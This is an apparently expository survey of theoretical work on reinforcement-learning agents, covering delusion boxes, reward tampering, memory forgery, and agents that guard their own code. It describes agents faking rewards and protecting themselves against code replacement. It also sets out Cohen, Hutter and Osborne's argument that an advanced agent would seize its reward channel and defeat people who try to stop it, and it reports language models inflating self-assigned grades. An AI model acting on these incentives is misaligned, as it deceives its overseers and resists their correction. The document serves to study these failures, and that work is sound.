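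A designer could make knowledge-seeking part of another agent. BayesExp, one of the algorithms in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, normally maximises reward, but switches to the information-seeking policy for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. This makes it a better explorer than AIXI, but also makes it more likely to discover a delusion box, which it will have an incentive to use when it goes back to maximising reward.

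### Utility computed from a model

*Environmental goals*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives a simple example of the gap Hibbard wanted to close. A designer wants an apricot on a plate. The agent receives a camera image, along with a reward signal whenever a person sees an apricot there and presses a button. The signal reliably indicates an apricot only as long as nobody breaks the link between the two.

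In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed to calculate utility in two stages. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its history. It picks the single program that best explains what has happened, allowing for the program's length:

$$\hat q = \arg\max_q \; P(h \mid q)\, \rho(q)$$

Programs here may use random numbers, so one program can describe a noisy world. The agent then computes utility from the model's internal states. Let $z$ be a possible history of those states:

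$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, \hat q)\; u_{\hat q}(h, z)$$

A newly built agent has no model of its environment, so it cannot yet use a model-based utility function. Hibbard therefore gives it a training utility function that makes it learn about the environment until some step $M$, when the model-based function takes over.

One of Hibbard's two examples amounts to a switch that holds its position for four steps and then takes a new position at random. The agent sees the switch's position unless it turns on a delusion box, which displays whatever the agent chooses. The agent's utility is 1 when its previous action correctly predicted the switch's position.

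During training, the agent can discover that the switch and the display are different. If it turns the box on for a step or two and then off, the display returns to the earlier position, so something other than the display must have stored that position. The agent's model therefore contains a variable for the switch, and the utility function refers to that variable.

An agent that keeps watching the switch can forecast three steps out of four with certainty and the fourth with probability 1/2, for an average utility of 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. An agent that compared its forecast with the display would leave the box on, because it could make the box show whatever it had forecast and score 1 every time.

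Hibbard argues that a model-based agent needs accurate estimates of the variables it cares about, and that using the delusion box makes those estimates less accurate. This holds only if the environment keeps surprising the agent. Hibbard concedes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to make observations. The box still doesn't help such an agent, because false observations don't move the switch, but using it may not harm the agent either. Hibbard also acknowledges that two examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

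Everitt and Hutter supplied a short theorem of this kind. They split the state of the world, $s$, into an inner state $\check s$ and the distortion $d_s$ of the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on $\check s$, the expected utility of an action is

$$\sum_{\check s} P(\check s \mid a)\, u(\check s)$$

Utility no longer depends on the distortion, so the agent has no incentive to cause one. If a distortion can change utility by at most $\varepsilon$, the agent can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by causing it.

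A utility function computed from a model of the world prevents self-deception only if it depends on the right part of the model. An agent's sensors are part of the world, so the reading on its reward sensor is also a function of the world's state. An agent with that reading as its utility function will tamper with the sensor.

### Finding the intended quantity

The difficulty of defining a model-based utility function depends on what the designer knows in advance. For chess, the designer can write the model and the utility function together. Hibbard says a model-based utility function is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment. The physical world is an intermediate case because the designer knows that it contains people, buildings and money, but not how a learning agent will represent them.

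For this case, Hibbard's utility function starts out as a specification, and the agent searches its learned model for something that matches it. His other example shows how this can succeed. The agent observes two on/off variables that usually run through a fixed cycle of seven steps. Two such variables have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps, so the simplest model that fits the observations has a third, hidden variable. The designer specifies "the environment variable that is not observed", which matches exactly one variable in the model.

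The earlier specification worked because the designer knew there would be exactly one match. Hibbard's more realistic specification is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to find John Smith and health in its model. The designer might supply an address, photographs and recordings to help the agent identify him. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist but does not describe them. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in the hope that something will. The match may also change as the model improves.

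Everitt and Hutter think this is the main drawback of the approach. If the agent's model is a neural network that its designers cannot interpret, they may have no way to identify the right part of it.

Hibbard responded to the objection that a model-based agent needs an accurate model in the 2013 note on wireheading. He argued that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and worse problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. This is a fair answer for gross errors, but it doesn't address the harder case, in which a model predicts every observation well but has no variable that corresponds to John Smith's health.

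### Agents that learn to predict their own values

The usual equations for value require looking ahead through every possible future, which no real agent can do. A limited agent also can't work out what it would decide with a faster computer without having that computer. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) replaced looking ahead with learning from the past.

At step $t$, the agent calculates how well things went from each earlier step $i$ onwards:

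$$v_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

The denominator scales up the short sums so recent steps are comparable with distant ones. The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations and looks for the program that best explains both. It then takes the action for which this program predicts the highest value. Because the program models the agent along with the environment, the agent can learn that more computing power tends to bring higher values. Hibbard compares this to predicting a chess program's rating from its search depth before anyone has built the deeper version.

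In this design, the agent's model simulates people, and utility comes from the values they assign to each history. Hibbard argues that if the agent uses people's latest values, it has an incentive to change people so that they are easier to satisfy. If it instead evaluates each choice by values frozen at one date, and its definition moves that date forward over time, it has an incentive to remove the part of its definition that moves the date.

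Hibbard's compromise uses the values people held just before each action, but checks whether people later rate the outcome more highly. For an action at step $i$, let $\delta(n)$ be the value that people at a later step $n$ assign to the events after the action, minus the value that people just before the action assign to the same events. In the strictest version, the agent records a value of 0 for the action if $\delta(n)$ is above zero at any later step. For example, if people would have rated the outcome 0.5 beforehand but rate it 0.9 afterwards, $\delta(n)$ is 0.4 and the action gets a value of 0. Milder versions use the average of $\delta(n)$ or its trend.

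The check compares people before and after an action, rather than with and without it, so it would penalise an agent that happened to act just before people changed their minds for their own reasons. It would also penalise an agent that taught people to enjoy music, but not one that made them harder to please. Because the check applies only to past actions, it protects people in future only if the agent's model generalises correctly. Hibbard doubts that anyone could prove that it will, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

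### Reward as evidence

Giving an agent rewards is easier than writing its utility function by hand. With value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this convenience without giving the agent an incentive to fake its rewards. A person or program has a true utility function $u^*$ that the agent doesn't know, and the agent uses the rewards it receives to work out what $u^*$ is.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ describes what will happen: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ there. $C$ describes what is valuable: $C(u)$ is the prior probability that $u$ is the true utility function. If the agent takes rewards at face value, a reward $r$ in state $s$ rules out every $u$ for which $u(s) \neq r$. The value of an action is

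$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

This doesn't help by itself. Every utility function consistent with a reward of $r$ assigns exactly $r$ to the present state, so the sum over $u$ equals $r$ and the agent is an ordinary reward-maximiser.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess-playing agent that can reach either a neutral position or a lost one. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, $u_1$, and 1/3 to a perverse one, $u_2$, that favours losing.

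| | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (probability 2/3) | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ (probability 1/3) | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. Only $u_2$ is compatible with a reward of 1 in a lost position, so the agent expects to become certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. By faking the reward, the agent also manufactures evidence for a goal that is easier to achieve.

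The remedy is to allow only actions that are consistency-preserving. For every state $s$ that the action might lead to, and every reward $r$, the two sets of beliefs must agree:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s), \quad \text{where } C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u:\,u(s)=r} C(u)$$

The agent must assign the same probability to observing a reward as to the state being worth that reward. Losing with the sensor stuck at 1 fails this test, because the agent is certain to observe 1 but assigns only a 1/3 probability to the lost position being worth 1.

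If the condition holds, the agent's average belief about $u^*$ after the reward equals its belief before it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing the milk should change what a person believes about it, but deciding to open the door should not. Putting this average into the equation for value gives

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

There is no longer a reward, so the agent cannot gain by faking it. In the chess example, losing is now worth $\frac{2}{3}(-1) + \frac{1}{3}(1) = -\frac{1}{3}$, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

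The condition allows some tampering. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes because the agent already expects to observe 0. In the lost position, neither a sensor stuck at 0 nor one that swaps 1 and −1 meets Everitt and Hutter's definition of consistency, although they say both do. The swap, for example, would raise the probability of observing 1 from 1/3 to 2/3. This error doesn't change what the agent chooses.

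A small simulation compared the two agents in 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four possible distortions. The reward-maximiser always chose the distortion that gave the highest reported reward. The constrained agent chose only among consistent actions, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate sensor.

The theorem assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensors are undistorted, and that at least one consistent action exists. To learn the *true* utility function, the agent also needs sensors that become distorted only when it deliberately distorts them. The analysis covers only one action followed by one reward.

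The designer must make $B$ and $C$ agree. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states in which the sensors are certain to be accurate and solving a set of linear equations for $C(u)$. Two well-chosen states were enough for the ten utility functions in their simulation. They leave open how much disagreement the method tolerates, which matters in practice because a learned $B$ is never exact and requiring strict equality could rule out every available action.

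The choice of candidate utility functions also matters, because if the candidates include "whatever the sensor reports", honest rewards can never be evidence against it. Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions will have too little prior weight to cause problems.

### Why advanced agents might seize their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent would take this kind of hypothesis seriously. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can find out which one determines the reward by putting a piece of paper marked "1"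 in front of the camera. It gets a reward of 1, and from then on it tries to control what the camera sees.

The argument needs six assumptions.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does. These include hypotheses about where its rewards come from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what learning is worth. A pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst environment it finds plausible, could be an exception, because it may not risk the test.
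3. It has no strong initial bias towards the box and against the camera. This depends on the setting. For an agent that has only ever played simulated chess, "the world is a chessboard" is a much shorter hypothesis than one that includes the computer running the simulation.
4. The test is possible and costs little. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards would find it relatively expensive.
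5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. Here, the achievement is lasting control over the reward. Confining the agent and its operator to a sealed room for the whole period it cares about might provide such an argument.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win. The weaker players here are the people who try to stop it.

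The first four assumptions lead to an agent that wants to control its reward, and the other two make it dangerous. An asteroid or an angry person could break the camera, and the agent can always spend more energy on protecting it. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth. The fifth assumption seems the weakest, since it treats the lack of proof that something is impossible as a reason to think it possible.

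The consistency condition would not necessarily prevent the test with the piece of paper. Suppose a value-learning agent gives probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that the camera's number is what counts, both in its predictions about reward and in its beliefs about value. It then assigns probability 0.1 both to receiving a reward of 1 and to the situation deserving a 1. These probabilities match, so the condition allows the test. When the reward turns out to be 1, the agent concludes that it should value what the camera sees. It has learned the wrong goal from an experiment that its designers never wanted it to run, but Everitt and Hutter's theorem still holds because the agent hasn't faked evidence about its goal.

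The main published objection, made in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that trained reinforcement-learning agents do not in general optimise reward. Training uses reward to adjust an agent's behaviour, and the resulting agent may care about chess, for example, without caring about the reward that made it good at the game. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply by the writer Gwern that a broad range of other algorithms do optimise reward. AIXI is one of them, because it is defined as an agent that maximises reward.

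Cohen's own answer is that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. For example, to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games with 50 attempts at each, an agent has to form theories about what produces reward in each game and act on them. This is persuasive about games, but the argument also depends on the agent extending its theories to the computer that stores the score, and the example doesn't settle whether it would.

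*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives conditions under which manipulating a measurement is strictly better for an agent than doing the task, and tests language models that grade their own work. The grading procedure was the same throughout, but the models inflated their grades when the grades determined their reward. This result doesn't settle whether the models were trying to get reward, because training could also have reinforced generous grading without giving them that aim.

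## Agents whose memories can be altered

An agent that falsifies its own inputs still remembers doing so, because in the standard model nothing can change its history. Orseau and Ring removed this protection in their 2012 paper on memory. In their model, the agent's code stays safe and its computing power unlimited, but the environment stores the agent's memory and can rewrite all of it at every step.

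In this model, the environment responds to each action with a complete memory $m$, a list of actions and observations that the agent takes to be its history. The agent uses $m$ in place of $h$ in the usual equations to choose its next action. If the environment doesn't alter the memory, it returns the old one with the latest action and one new observation added. But it can also return a shorter list or a history that never happened.

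Orseau and Ring begin with agents that do not suspect their memories can be altered, and ask what such an agent could discover by examining its memory. They use four definitions.

- A memory is true if it contains one action and one observation for every step so far, and if every earlier memory appears unchanged at its start.
- A memory is counterfeit if it is not true.
- A memory is policy-consistent if every recorded action is the one the agent's policy would have chosen, given the record up to that point.
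- A memory is watch-consistent if it records as many steps as have really taken place, which an agent with a reliable clock could check.

The first definition also needs each new entry to record the action the agent actually took, a condition that Orseau and Ring leave implicit.

### Checking the record against the policy

Orseau and Ring prove that an agent can detect some alterations to its memory. Suppose the memory records action $a$ at step $k$, but the agent's deterministic policy chooses a different action when given the earlier part of the record. If the record were true, that earlier part would have been the agent's memory at step $k$, and the agent would have taken the action its policy chooses. The memory must therefore have been altered. The agent can run this test because it still has its original code. If the environment could change the code too, a mismatch might only mean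 that an earlier version of the agent had chosen differently.

The test catches a false observation only when the true one would have led to different actions later. On the two-lever machine from the first section, the reinforcement-learning agent always tries the right lever first, so a memory that starts with a pull of the left lever has been altered. But if the right lever paid 1 and the environment changes the record to 0 after that first pull, the test finds nothing wrong, because the agent would have pulled the right lever in either case. The agent then switches to the left lever, which pays 0.4 a pull. If the environment changes the record after two pulls of the right lever, it also has to replace the second with a pull of the left lever to pass the test, because an agent that saw a payout of 0 would have switched.

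### An environment that keeps rewinding

Orseau and Ring use an environment that repeats a simple procedure to show that complicated behaviour, however elaborate, does not guarantee that an agent will eventually catch every forger.

1. For $N$ steps, with $N$ greater than 2, it behaves honestly and the memory grows by $N$ entries.
2. It then deletes the newer half of those entries and replaces the last remaining observation with a different one.

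With $N = 4$, each round takes five steps, four that lengthen the memory and one that shortens it by two entries. After 1,000 steps the agent remembers 400, and the environment has altered its memory 200 times. Every recorded action is still a real response to the observations recorded before it, because the environment changes an observation only when it is the last in the record and no recorded action follows it.

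The environment also gets more information about the agent than the agent can tell. It records the agent's response to one observation, rewinds the agent, and records its response to another, as a player reloads a saved game to try a different move. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, point out that safety tests of AI agents in simulated environments depend on similar forgetting. The tests are informative only if the agent cannot tell a simulation from the real world, so it must also not remember whether it has been in a simulation before.

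A clock defeats the rewinding environment, since 400 remembered steps do not match 1,000 elapsed ones.

### Forging a past of the right length

To get past both the clock and the policy test, the environment has to fill in the missing steps with the actions the agent *would* have taken in a past that never happened. The environment is a computer program and a universal agent's policy is incomputable, so the environment cannot work out these actions by running the agent. It can only do so if the agent's behaviour has become simple enough to predict.

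Orseau and Ring argue that the prediction-seeking agent becomes predictable. They consider two environments that never alter its memory, one always showing 0 and the other always showing 1. The agent makes finitely many errors in each, and they argue that its behaviour is computable after that, for instance because it takes the same action forever. Suppose this has happened in both environments by step $T$. A third environment shows 0 for $T$ steps, then switches the agent's memory at every step between the histories from the first two, so that the agent remembers only ones at one step and only zeros at the next. A program can generate these histories from a finite list of the agent's early actions and a simple rule for the later ones. Every memory passes both tests, and the number of alterations grows without limit.

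This is one of Orseau and Ring's "statements", and its step from accurate prediction to computable behaviour is not rigorous. Once the agent predicts well, its actions are nearly equal in value, but its remaining uncertainty could still determine which one it chooses, and no program can compute that uncertainty exactly. The argument also shows only that a suitable environment exists. A real adversary would have to obtain the list of early actions.

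The argument for the reinforcement-learning agent is similar. In some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour. A designer could add an exploration strategy, but the agent must still spend an ever larger share of its time collecting reward. If a program can predict when the agent will collect reward, the environment can alter its memory at those times.

The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to deceive. If a program could always predict its actions, two environments could look identical to the agent and differ only in what would follow the actions it never takes. The agent would never tell them apart, which would contradict Orseau's convergence theorem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* states that this theorem covers all deterministic computable environments. Orseau and Ring conclude that no environment can alter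 this agent's memory infinitely often and still pass both tests.

They add that the environment might not have to predict anything if it could turn the real history into a different one that still fits the policy, for example by swapping every 0 and 1. That swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but they do not show that every such transformation fails. The conclusion also limits the number of forgeries but not the damage, since a single false observation can make the agent discard a program that describes everything else correctly.

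Encrypting the memory would help only where the environment gives the agent some influence over its contents, and the environment that always shows 0 gives it none. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls the situation hopeless for an agent whose memory is fully exposed, and considers an agent that also has a small secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor change. The agent would keep secret keys there and use them to compute codes that authenticate the rest of its memory. With these codes it could detect an invented past, but not a genuine earlier memory that the environment had restored, so the secure memory would also need a step counter.

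### Why a random policy can do better

In the standard model, an agent that knows its environment never needs to act at random, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. Orseau and Ring prove that this is not always true when the environment controls the agent's memory. Their proof uses an environment that can be illustrated with two actions, left and right.

- At steps 1 and 2, the agent gets a reward of 0 whatever it does, and the environment leaves it with the same memory $m_0$ each time. The environment keeps its own note of the action at step 2.
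- From step 3 on, if the agent repeats its step-2 action, it gets 0 and the memory $m_0$ again. If it takes the other action, it gets a reward of 1 and a different memory, $m_1$.

A deterministic agent takes the same action whenever it has the same memory. It has $m_0$ at step 2 and again at step 3, so it repeats its action, gets 0 and is back at $m_0$, and this goes on forever. Its average reward is 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step differs from its step-2 action half the time, for an average of 1/2. (Orseau and Ring give the coin-tosser's average as $1/|A|$ for any number of actions $|A|$. Their construction seems to give $1 - 1/|A|$, which is the same only for two.)

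A deterministic agent would not benefit from even complete knowledge of these rules, but a random agent could use it to do better than the coin-tosser. Suppose that with memory $m_0$ it goes left with probability 0.99, and with memory $m_1$ it always goes right. Its step-2 action is almost certainly left. After about a hundred steps, on average, one of its rare moves to the right earns a reward, and the memory of that reward keeps it going right. Its long-run average reward is about 0.995. If the designer removes the last 1% of randomness, the average drops to 0.

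Game theorists had found the same effect in forgetful people. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who wants to leave a highway at the second exit. The payoff is 4 for taking the second exit, 0 for taking the first and 1 for driving past both. The exits look alike, and the driver cannot remember having passed one. A deterministic rule earns at most 1, by never exiting. Exiting with probability 1/3 at each exit earns an expected $\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3}\cdot 4 + \frac{4}{9}\cdot 1 = \frac{4}{3}$.

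Piccione and Rubinstein prove that choosing at random along the way can beat every fixed rule only if the decision-maker can reach the same memory state twice in one run, which they call absentmindedness. Forgetting facts without returning to an earlier memory state is not enough. Orseau and Ring's environment creates absentmindedness by returning the deterministic agent to $m_0$ at every step.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, gave a related example that involves no tampering. An agent with no memory cannot tell two states apart. In the first state, action A gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the second, where action B gives $R$ and moves it back. The wrong action gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes the same action gains $R$ at most once and then loses $R$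 at every step, while one that chooses by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average. An agent that could remember its last action would alternate and gain $R$ at every step after at most one loss, so randomness here is a partial substitute for memory.

Random actions can also help agents with reliable memories, but for a different reason. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a theorem that, for any margin below 1/4 on a value scale from 0 to 1, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, eventually stays within that margin of the best achievable value in every environment. This limit applies to agents learning an unknown environment, whereas an agent whose memory can be altered may need to randomise even if it knows its environment.

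The randomness has to be genuine, because a pseudorandom number generator computes each number from a stored internal state. If that state is in the agent's memory, the environment can reset it and make the agent repeat the same action. Randomising also weakens the agent's defence against forgery. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could check its history, and the policy test is useless for the coin-tosser because every sequence of recorded actions is equally likely.

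### The probability of a memory

The last agent in the paper knows that its memory may be false, so it doesn't know its past, including its own actions, or even how many steps have gone by. Orseau and Ring define its best policy in principle as the stochastic policy with the highest expected utility at the start, averaged over all environments under the prior. But this definition doesn't specify, for an agent with memory $m$, how probable that memory is or which environment probably produced it.

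They first consider an agent that only watches. Let $q_t$ be the memory that program $q$ writes at step $t$, and let $w_t$ be the weight of step $t$, taken from the horizon function and scaled so that the weights sum to 1. The probability of finding oneself with memory $m$ at some unknown time is then

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q \rho(q) \sum_{t:\; q_t = m} w_t$$

An environment that writes $m$ at every step contributes its full prior weight. One that writes every possible memory once, reaching $m$ at step 10, contributes only its prior weight times $w_{10}$. The step weights must favour early steps, since equal weights on infinitely many steps cannot sum to 1.

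A regress arises when the agent also acts. To choose an action, it has to work out what it will do with the memory it receives next. By then it will no longer have its present memory, so it will have to consider every memory it might have had before and what it would have done with each. But what it would have done depends on the policy it is now trying to choose. AIXI avoids this regress because it knows its past and only has to calculate forwards.

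Orseau and Ring break the circle by averaging over all the actions the agent could have taken. Writing $q(a_1 \ldots a_t)$ for the memory that $q$ writes after those actions, they propose

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q \rho(q) \sum_t w_t \cdot \frac{\text{number of sequences with } q(a_1 \ldots a_t) = m}{|A|^t}$$

One of their examples compares three environments for an agent with two actions, 0 and 1. The table gives the factor that multiplies each environment's prior weight when the memory is 20 symbols long.

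| Environment | Memory is 20 ones | Memory is an irregular string |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat: the memory is the list of the agent's actions | $w_{20}/2^{20}$ | $w_{20}/2^{20}$ |
| Static: the memory is always this string | 1 | 1 |
| Print ones: after $t$ steps the memory is $t$ ones | $w_{20}$ | 0 |

For the irregular string, the static program has to contain the whole string, so its prior weight is about $2^{-20}$. This cancels the copycat's factor of $2^{-20}$, and leaving aside the length of the copycat program, the static environment is still favored by a factor of about $1/w_{20}$. If the weights halve at every step, that factor is about a million, and the agent would conclude that its memory is a fixed string and not a record of what it did. With weights of $2^{-K(t)}$, which fall about as slowly as possible, the two environments are nearly equally probable.

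The averaging treats the agent as if it had always chosen its actions by tossing coins, even if the agent knows its own policy. In the copycat environment, an agent that always takes action 1 is certain to remember 20 ones after 20 steps, but the formula gives this memory a probability of about one in a million.

It is also unclear how to count a memory that occurs more than once. Suppose Piccione and Rubinstein's driver tosses a coin at each exit to decide whether to turn off. The driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on half of them, so counting visits gives a probability of 2/3 of being at the first. Dividing each trip's probability equally among its visits gives 3/4. Orseau and Ring's formula, with weights that halve from the first exit to the second, gives 4/5. Piccione and Rubinstein, who discuss the first two rules, have no firm view about which is right, though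 they show that the second can lead a person to accept bets that lose money on average. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

Even if the probabilities were settled, it would still be unclear how the agent should choose its actions. A driver who plans to exit with probability 1/3, and who counts visits, will believe at an intersection that it is the first with probability 0.6. Given that belief, the best rule to follow from there on is to exit with probability 2/3. But a driver who always followed that rule would earn 1 per trip, less than the 4/3 from the original plan. The driver has no reason to change the original plan if the choice at the other intersection is treated as already fixed, because exiting and driving on are then both worth 1.6. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan meets this condition, but inferior plans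 can meet it too. Tewolde and colleagues nevertheless have their algorithms search for plans that meet it, because finding the best plan is NP-hard. Orseau and Ring suggest that their formula could support equations like AIXI's, in which the agent chooses afresh at every step. The driver's case shows that such an agent could do worse than if it had kept to the policy it would have chosen at the start.

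## Survival when the environment can change the agent's code

When the environment can falsify only the agent's memory, the agent's program stays intact, so the agent still reasons correctly, even about a false past. Ring and Orseau had already removed this protection in the second half of their 2011 paper on delusion, where the environment can both read and write the agent's program. Hibbard's proof that an agent will keep its own policy does not protect against such changes. He conceded in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent may be unable to stop others from corrupting its implementation.

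The program is now a piece of text inside the inner environment. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs it, and nothing in the model can damage that computer or switch it off.

### The fully modifiable agent

The agent's action has three parts:

$$a = (d, \check a, c')$$

Here $d$ programs the delusion box (the filter on the agent's observations), $\check a$ acts on the inner environment, and $c'$ is the program the agent proposes to run next. The observation is $o = (x, c)$, where $x$ is the box's output and $c$ is the program that will actually run next. The environment may return the proposed $c'$, the old program or something else. Because $c$ does not pass through the box, the agent can falsify its reward but not the record of its own code.

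The initial program $c_0$ takes the action with the highest value, where

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o=(x,c)} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|hao|)\,u(hao) + v_t\big(hao\,c(hao)\big)\,\big]$$

In the earlier equation for self-modification, the last term contained $c'$, the program the agent had chosen. Now it contains $c$, and the agent has to average over the programs that the environment might return. If the environment always returns $c'$, the two equations agree.

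An agent is mortal here if the environment can replace its program with one that no longer pursues its utility function. The interaction continues after the replacement, and the equation still includes the utility of what follows. Later authors instead treat death as the end of the interaction.

For example, suppose a reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward of 0.4 per step and gives equal weight to the next ten rewards. It has one chance to take a reward of 1 instead of 0.4, but with probability $p$ the environment will then replace its program with one that receives no reward. Refusing is worth 4. Accepting is worth $1 + 3.6(1-p)$, which is more than 4 if $p$ is below 1/6, so the agent will accept a moderate risk to its code for a better reward. If the agent has a delusion box, it can already get a reward of 1 at every step. Refusing is then worth 10 and accepting is worth $10 - 9p$,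 so the agent refuses however small the risk is.

### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau define a survival agent to describe this kind of caution. Its utility at step $k$ is 1 if $c_k = c_0$ and 0 otherwise, and it has the same horizon function as the reinforcement-learning agent. The text of the two programs must match, so switching to a faster program that made all the same choices would count as death, although Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent could install such a program without loss. If the environment deletes the code and later restores it, the survival agent loses only the utility of the steps in between.

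Such an agent has some reason to explore, because it can avoid dangers more easily if it knows about them. But Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments it will stop exploring permanently. In their example environment, $q_A$, action 1 leaves the agent's code unchanged, and action 0, the only other action, makes the environment delete the code for one step and restore it on the next, which works like a negative reward.

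The proof method comes from Orseau (2010), *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, which used it to show that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal. In outline, $q_A$ correctly predicts everything that happens, so its share of the agent's belief never falls, and trying action 0 always has some minimum expected loss. Action 0 could only help by avoiding a danger that action 1 might bring, and this danger looks less likely the longer action 1 proves harmless.

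Suppose the agent adds up utility over the next ten steps and gives $q_A$ a probability of 0.9. It gives a probability of 0.05 to a world in which it will lose its code for all ten steps unless it takes action 0. Trying action 0 would then lose 0.9 in expected utility and gain at most 0.5, so the agent keeps taking action 1.

If the environment changes after the agent last tries action 0, the agent will not find out. Action 0 might have become harmless, and might even reveal how to prevent a permanent deletion at step 1,000, but the agent will keep taking action 1 until the deletion happens.

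### The equivalence

Ring and Orseau then compare the survival agent with a reinforcement-learning agent that has a delusion box. They assume two special conditions.

- Only two programs can ever run: the agent's original program $c_0$ and a fixed simpleton. The simpleton always takes the same action in the inner environment, proposes itself as the next program, and sets the box to output 0, so its reward is always 0.
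- The agent's observation has room for the complete output of the inner environment beside the falsified reward. The agent can therefore report a reward of 1 to itself and still see what is really happening.

Under these conditions, they argue, the informed reinforcement-learning agent, which knows the true environment, is equivalent to the informed survival agent.

To prove this, let $s_k$ be 1 if $c_k = c_0$ and 0 if $c_k$ is the simpleton. The program that acts at step $k$ is $c_{k-1}$, which the environment returned at the end of the previous step. If that program is the simpleton, the reward $r_k$ is 0. If it is the agent's own program, the reward is at most 1, and the agent can make it exactly 1 by using the box. Under any policy, therefore,

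$$r_k \leq s_{k-1}$$

and the two sides are equal if the agent always sets the box to report 1. Using the box does not affect the agent's chances of keeping its code, provided that the inner environment does not react to how the agent has programmed the box. An optimal agent therefore reports a reward of 1 to itself throughout the period it cares about, and chooses its other actions to maximise the expected value of

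$$\sum_k w(t,k)\; s_{k-1}$$

The survival agent maximises this same sum, but with $s_k$ instead of $s_{k-1}$. Ring and Orseau do not mention the difference. They define the survival agent by $c_t = c_0$, but in the argument they give its utility function as $c_{t-1} = c_0$.

The shift has a small effect at the end of the horizon. If both agents count steps $t$ to $t+m$, the first term in the reinforcement-learning agent's sum is $s_{t-1}$, which is already settled when it decides. Its last term is $s_{t+m-1}$, so it ignores whether its code survives step $t+m$, which the survival agent counts. When $m=0$, the reinforcement-learning agent maximizes only its next reward and has no reason to protect its code. Extending its horizon by one step makes the two agents match. With a constant discount factor, they match without this correction because the shift only multiplies the value of future survival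 by $\gamma$.

The equivalence also applies only to what the agents do in the inner environment. They may program the box differently, since the survival agent gains nothing from false rewards.

*On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) covers the opposite direction, showing that a survival problem can be turned into a reinforcement-learning problem with a specific reward function. This is less surprising than Ring and Orseau's result, because here the designer rewards the agent for surviving. In Ring and Orseau's result, the designer may have meant to reward something else, such as chess or housework, but the delusion box makes that intention irrelevant.

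### What the conditions exclude

The reinforcement-learning agent would make the same choices if the simpleton always earned some fixed reward $b$ below 1 instead of 0, because the agent's utility would then be $b + (1-b)s_{k-1}$. The important restriction is that there is only one possible replacement.

Suppose the agent's original code earns a reward of 1 per step, and the environment could replace it with code that earns 0 or code that earns 0.9. The agent must choose between a plan with a 10% risk of the first replacement and a plan with a 20% risk of the second. The survival agent chooses the first plan because it then keeps its code with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. The reinforcement-learning agent chooses the second because it gives an average reward of $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$ per step, compared with 0.9 for the first.

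If the replacement also set the box to report 1, the reinforcement-learning agent would be indifferent to losing its code, and could even write the replacement itself. The Simpleton Gambit exploits the same indifference. A reward-maximiser protects its code only if no other program would bring it as much reward.

The second condition lets the agent watch for threats while its reward reads 1. An agent that had to blank out its camera image to fake the reward might not notice them. The informed agent does not strictly need the condition, because Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic programs and an agent that knows the true program can calculate every observation in advance. The condition matters if the environment is random or the agent still has to learn about it.

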